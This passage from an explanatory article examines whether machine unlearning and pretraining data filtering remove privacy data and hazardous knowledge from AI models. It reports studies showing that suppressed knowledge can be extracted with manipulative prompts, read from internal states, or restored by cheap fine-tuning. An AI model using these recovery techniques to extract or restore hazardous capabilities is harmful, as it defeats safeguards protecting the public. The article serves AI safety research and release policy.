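| Erase personal data under Article 17 | Uncertain. The developer would have to delete its stored copies, and the model would pass only if nobody could reasonably obtain personal data from it |
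| Remove data that the model has already trained on | No. The developer has to use the method from the start |
| Delete every model developed even partly with the data, as in the Everalbum order | Probably not, because the data helped to select the training images |

The method also can't handle requests to withdraw data from the permanent dataset. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues assume that nobody will withdraw the pretraining data, and say that this is easy to arrange in many practical cases. It would be hard to arrange for data collected from the web, including ImageNet's photographs, because the people who took or appear in them may have rights over them.

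## Can unlearning remove hazardous knowledge from large language models?

No published method reliably removes hazardous knowledge from large language models. Most methods researchers have tested make a model less likely to give a dangerous answer but leave much of the knowledge in its weights. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data works better, although further training can teach the model what it missed, in some cases for less than $100.

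### Why removing documents is not enough

Someone who withdraws photographs can tell the developer which files to delete, but hazardous knowledge has no complete forget set. The same facts appear in many documents, and a model can infer some of them from others.

Suppose a developer wanted to remove knowledge of how to make mayonnaise from a language model. The developer could delete every mayonnaise recipe they found in the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The remaining data would still include recipes for aioli, a novel in which a cook makes the sauce, and chemistry pages explaining how egg yolk keeps oil and water mixed, so the retrained model could probably still produce a decent recipe. Yet the unlearning would be perfect by the competition's definition, with an ε of 0, because the deleted recipes would have no influence on the new weights.

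The developer could add aioli, hollandaise and the chemistry of emulsions to the forget set. But the model would then also know less about paint, cosmetics and medicines, and it might still have learned the recipe from a page the developer missed. Virology and cybersecurity pose the same problem because vaccine researchers and network defenders need much of the knowledge an attacker would use.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted content in a model's outputs. Removal works on separate items in a dataset, such as one scientific paper, so it can't target a general concept that the model has pieced together from many items. In their example, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman, and the model might still generate pictures that resemble him.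 They conclude that unlearning may bring limited benefits but is not a general way to control what generative models do.

Triantafillou, Kairouz and Hayes co-wrote both the paper and the competition report, so this criticism comes partly from people who helped set the competition's standard. Dumoulin did not co-write the paper.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shares no authors with the competition report but reaches a similar conclusion. For safety, Barez and colleagues want a changed model to no longer show or retain the knowledge in the forget set. This goal differs from resembling a retrained model, and the retrained model in the mayonnaise example would not meet it. They argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept. They call privacy "unlearning's most viable application" because it involves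 specific, identifiable data.

The argument applies less to facts that nobody could infer, such as an obscure measurement that appears in only two documents. Deleting both documents would probably remove the fact, but a developer would still have to know it was dangerous and find both copies.

### What unlearned models still know

Researchers often test the removal of hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The benchmark is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge related to serious threats but leave out the most sensitive details. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. Researchers typically try to reduce the model's score to that level without lowering its scores on other subjects.

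A low score shows that the model no longer picks the right option, but it may still have the knowledge. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported that retraining unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts also brought back others that the models could not have inferred from them. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside publicly available models to which other researchers had applied unlearning using the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

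The Chinese news site ifeng reports the study's figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). On the usual test, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

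This result shows that the 14 models' low scores were poor evidence that the knowledge had been removed. The models still might not be able to help an attacker, because recognising the right answer among four is easier than explaining it. The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, or may hold it in a form that this test doesn't detect.

The study also suggests how unlearning methods hide knowledge. With some methods, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal calculations. According to ifeng, these include the methods that looked most successful on the usual test. Other methods let the model compute the answer through most of its layers, then suppress it near the end. In several models, some of the suppressed answers depended on changes to only a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons.

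*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared the text that unlearned models produced with what a separate decoder could read from their internal states. On a set of fictional biographies, almost all the methods left more of the targeted information readable in the models' internal states than appeared in their answers. One method had done well in an earlier study that used a simpler internal test, so a good result can depend on the test, as it did with the membership inference attacks on image classifiers.

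### High scores and leaking answers

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, measured how often an unlearned model reveals information when someone tries hard to extract it. The team trained a small language model on all of TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, and then used several methods to make it forget some of them.

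In the main test, the model had to forget two authors, who were the subject of 40 questions. A second language model wrote manipulative versions of each question in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

| Unlearning method | What it does | Forget quality | Tests that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Penalises the answers to be forgotten | 0.919 | 72.8% |
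| SimNPO | Uses a simpler version of the same penalty | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects the model's internal representations | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

The method with an almost perfect forget-quality score leaked in about three-quarters of the tests, only 13 percentage points less often than the model that had not unlearned anything.

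TOFU's "forget quality" is a weaker measure than the competition's forgetting quality. The competition compared hundreds of unlearned and retrained models separately on each photograph. TOFU compares a single unlearned model with a single retrained one, using one statistic across all the questions. Its score is the p-value of a test for a difference between the two, so a score near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference. With only 40 questions, the test could easily miss one. The leaks therefore show that this score is unreliable, but they provide little evidence of how a method with a high score in the competition would fare.

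The leak rates may also be too high. The judging model scored each response from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person who checked ten responses agreed with seven of the decisions. In the other three, the model had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

The 87.5% comes from a model that had learned the biographies. Telling leaks from lucky guesses also requires the rate for a model that had never seen them. In the paper's main illustration, an unlearned model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model without the biography might well guess that from the surname. The mayonnaise problem therefore also affects a benchmark whose designers invented every fact in it.

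The experiment also used harmless facts that a small model had recently learned. Hazardous knowledge in a large model comes from many documents in its original training, which probably makes it harder to remove.

### Distilling the model after unlearning

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could try to copy the model's behaviour without the hidden knowledge through distillation, which trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". A student that starts with random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it may never acquire knowledge that no longer appears in them.

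Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* and developed a version that needs less computation, called UNDO. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, damages the weights of a copy with random noise, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the copy then takes more computation. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted retraining about as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data, while using 60–80% of the computation needed to train such a model. UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP.

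Those savings are modest for a developer who can't afford to retrain a large model. Distillation also depends on how well the first step suppressed the knowledge. Student models usually learn from the teacher's probabilities. In the Anthropic study, most models' probabilities still often favoured the right answer, so a student trained on them might learn those answers too.

### Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

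Pretraining data filtering avoids the need for unlearning by removing unwanted material from the data before the model is first trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach on language models. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, filtered out material related to biological threats and then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Three of them, Casper, Kirk and Gal, had also co-written the critical paper by Barez and colleagues.

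The filtered models did worse on questions about biological threats but about as well as before on general ones. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute says filtering can resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Casper was optimistic, saying in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

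That now looks too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out that restoring the lost performance in *Deep Ignorance* took up to 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training. Unlearned models usually need far less, but the researchers estimate that even this much training would cost less than $100 at current prices. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which will not always be true.

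O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find what its developer had filtered out.

### The test on protein models

Maiwald's team, which includes several AISI researchers, studied data filtering in models that learn from protein sequences. These models help biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually release the weights, and some already filter viral data out of the training set.

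The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Scaling up the filtered models improved their predictions about mutations in viral proteins only 36% as much as scaling up the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% for other proteins. But most of the loss occurred in a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the effect on the rest.

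Further training on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost no more than about $80 and used at most 0.4% as many tokens as the original training. The cost rose with model size, so it might be much higher for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but nobody has tested that.

The result doesn't transfer directly to language models. Anyone who has gathered the documents filtered out of a language model's training data already has much of the knowledge. Protein sequences are less useful by themselves, but further training on them restores the model's ability to make predictions. Filtering may therefore be a weaker safeguard for protein models than for language models.

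### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model can keep much of a skill even when its developer removes material about it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large language model with public weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

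This is weak evidence against filtering pretraining data, because Moonshot may not have filtered that data at all. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training, so the base model could have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot removed anything. The small drop does fit the argument by Barez and colleagues, since finding and exploiting software flaws draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

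### Building in a removable part

A developer may want vetted virologists to have knowledge that it withholds from the public. Filtering would require training two separate models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the training software reaches a text on virology, for example, it updates only the virology group and freezes the rest of the network. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users.

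In tests with four subjects, one training run produced a model that the developer could configure in 16 ways. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering and was about as hard to reverse. An unlearning method in the same comparison only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brought it back.

Developers have to use GRAM from the start of training, so it can't fix an existing model. The largest model in the tests had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models, and it acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM or filtering to separate.

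### What partial suppression is worth

When a developer keeps the weights private, users can send requests but can't alter neurons or read internal states, and they can retrain the model only if the developer sells that as a service. Suppression can then be useful even if it only hides the knowledge. When Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven other languages and asked them plainly, only about 3% of the answers leaked the knowledge. They measured leakage differently in this test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 72.8% to 84.3% for manipulative prompts, but it suggests that people who simply ask will rarely get the information.

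A persistent attacker would do better, but would probably need many attempts. The developer can watch for these attempts, block the account and fix the weakness. It can also add filters that check requests and answers. Suppression is one of several obstacles in this setting, and the developer can keep improving it.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download it, remove its filters and train it further in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. The same access makes it easier to strip out the model's refusals, a danger raised in the competition report. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes suppressing knowledge after training as plausibly effective only where the developer monitors how people use the model. A developer deciding whether to release weights should assume that an unlearned model still contains the hazardous knowledge.

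Filtering offers more protection in that situation, because an attacker has to find the missing material and know how to train a model on it. This could stop someone with little skill or patience, but the training would be a minor expense for a competent group with access to the data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Because filtering can be reversed for $80, it can't by itself justify releasing a protein model if the removed sequences are easy to obtain.
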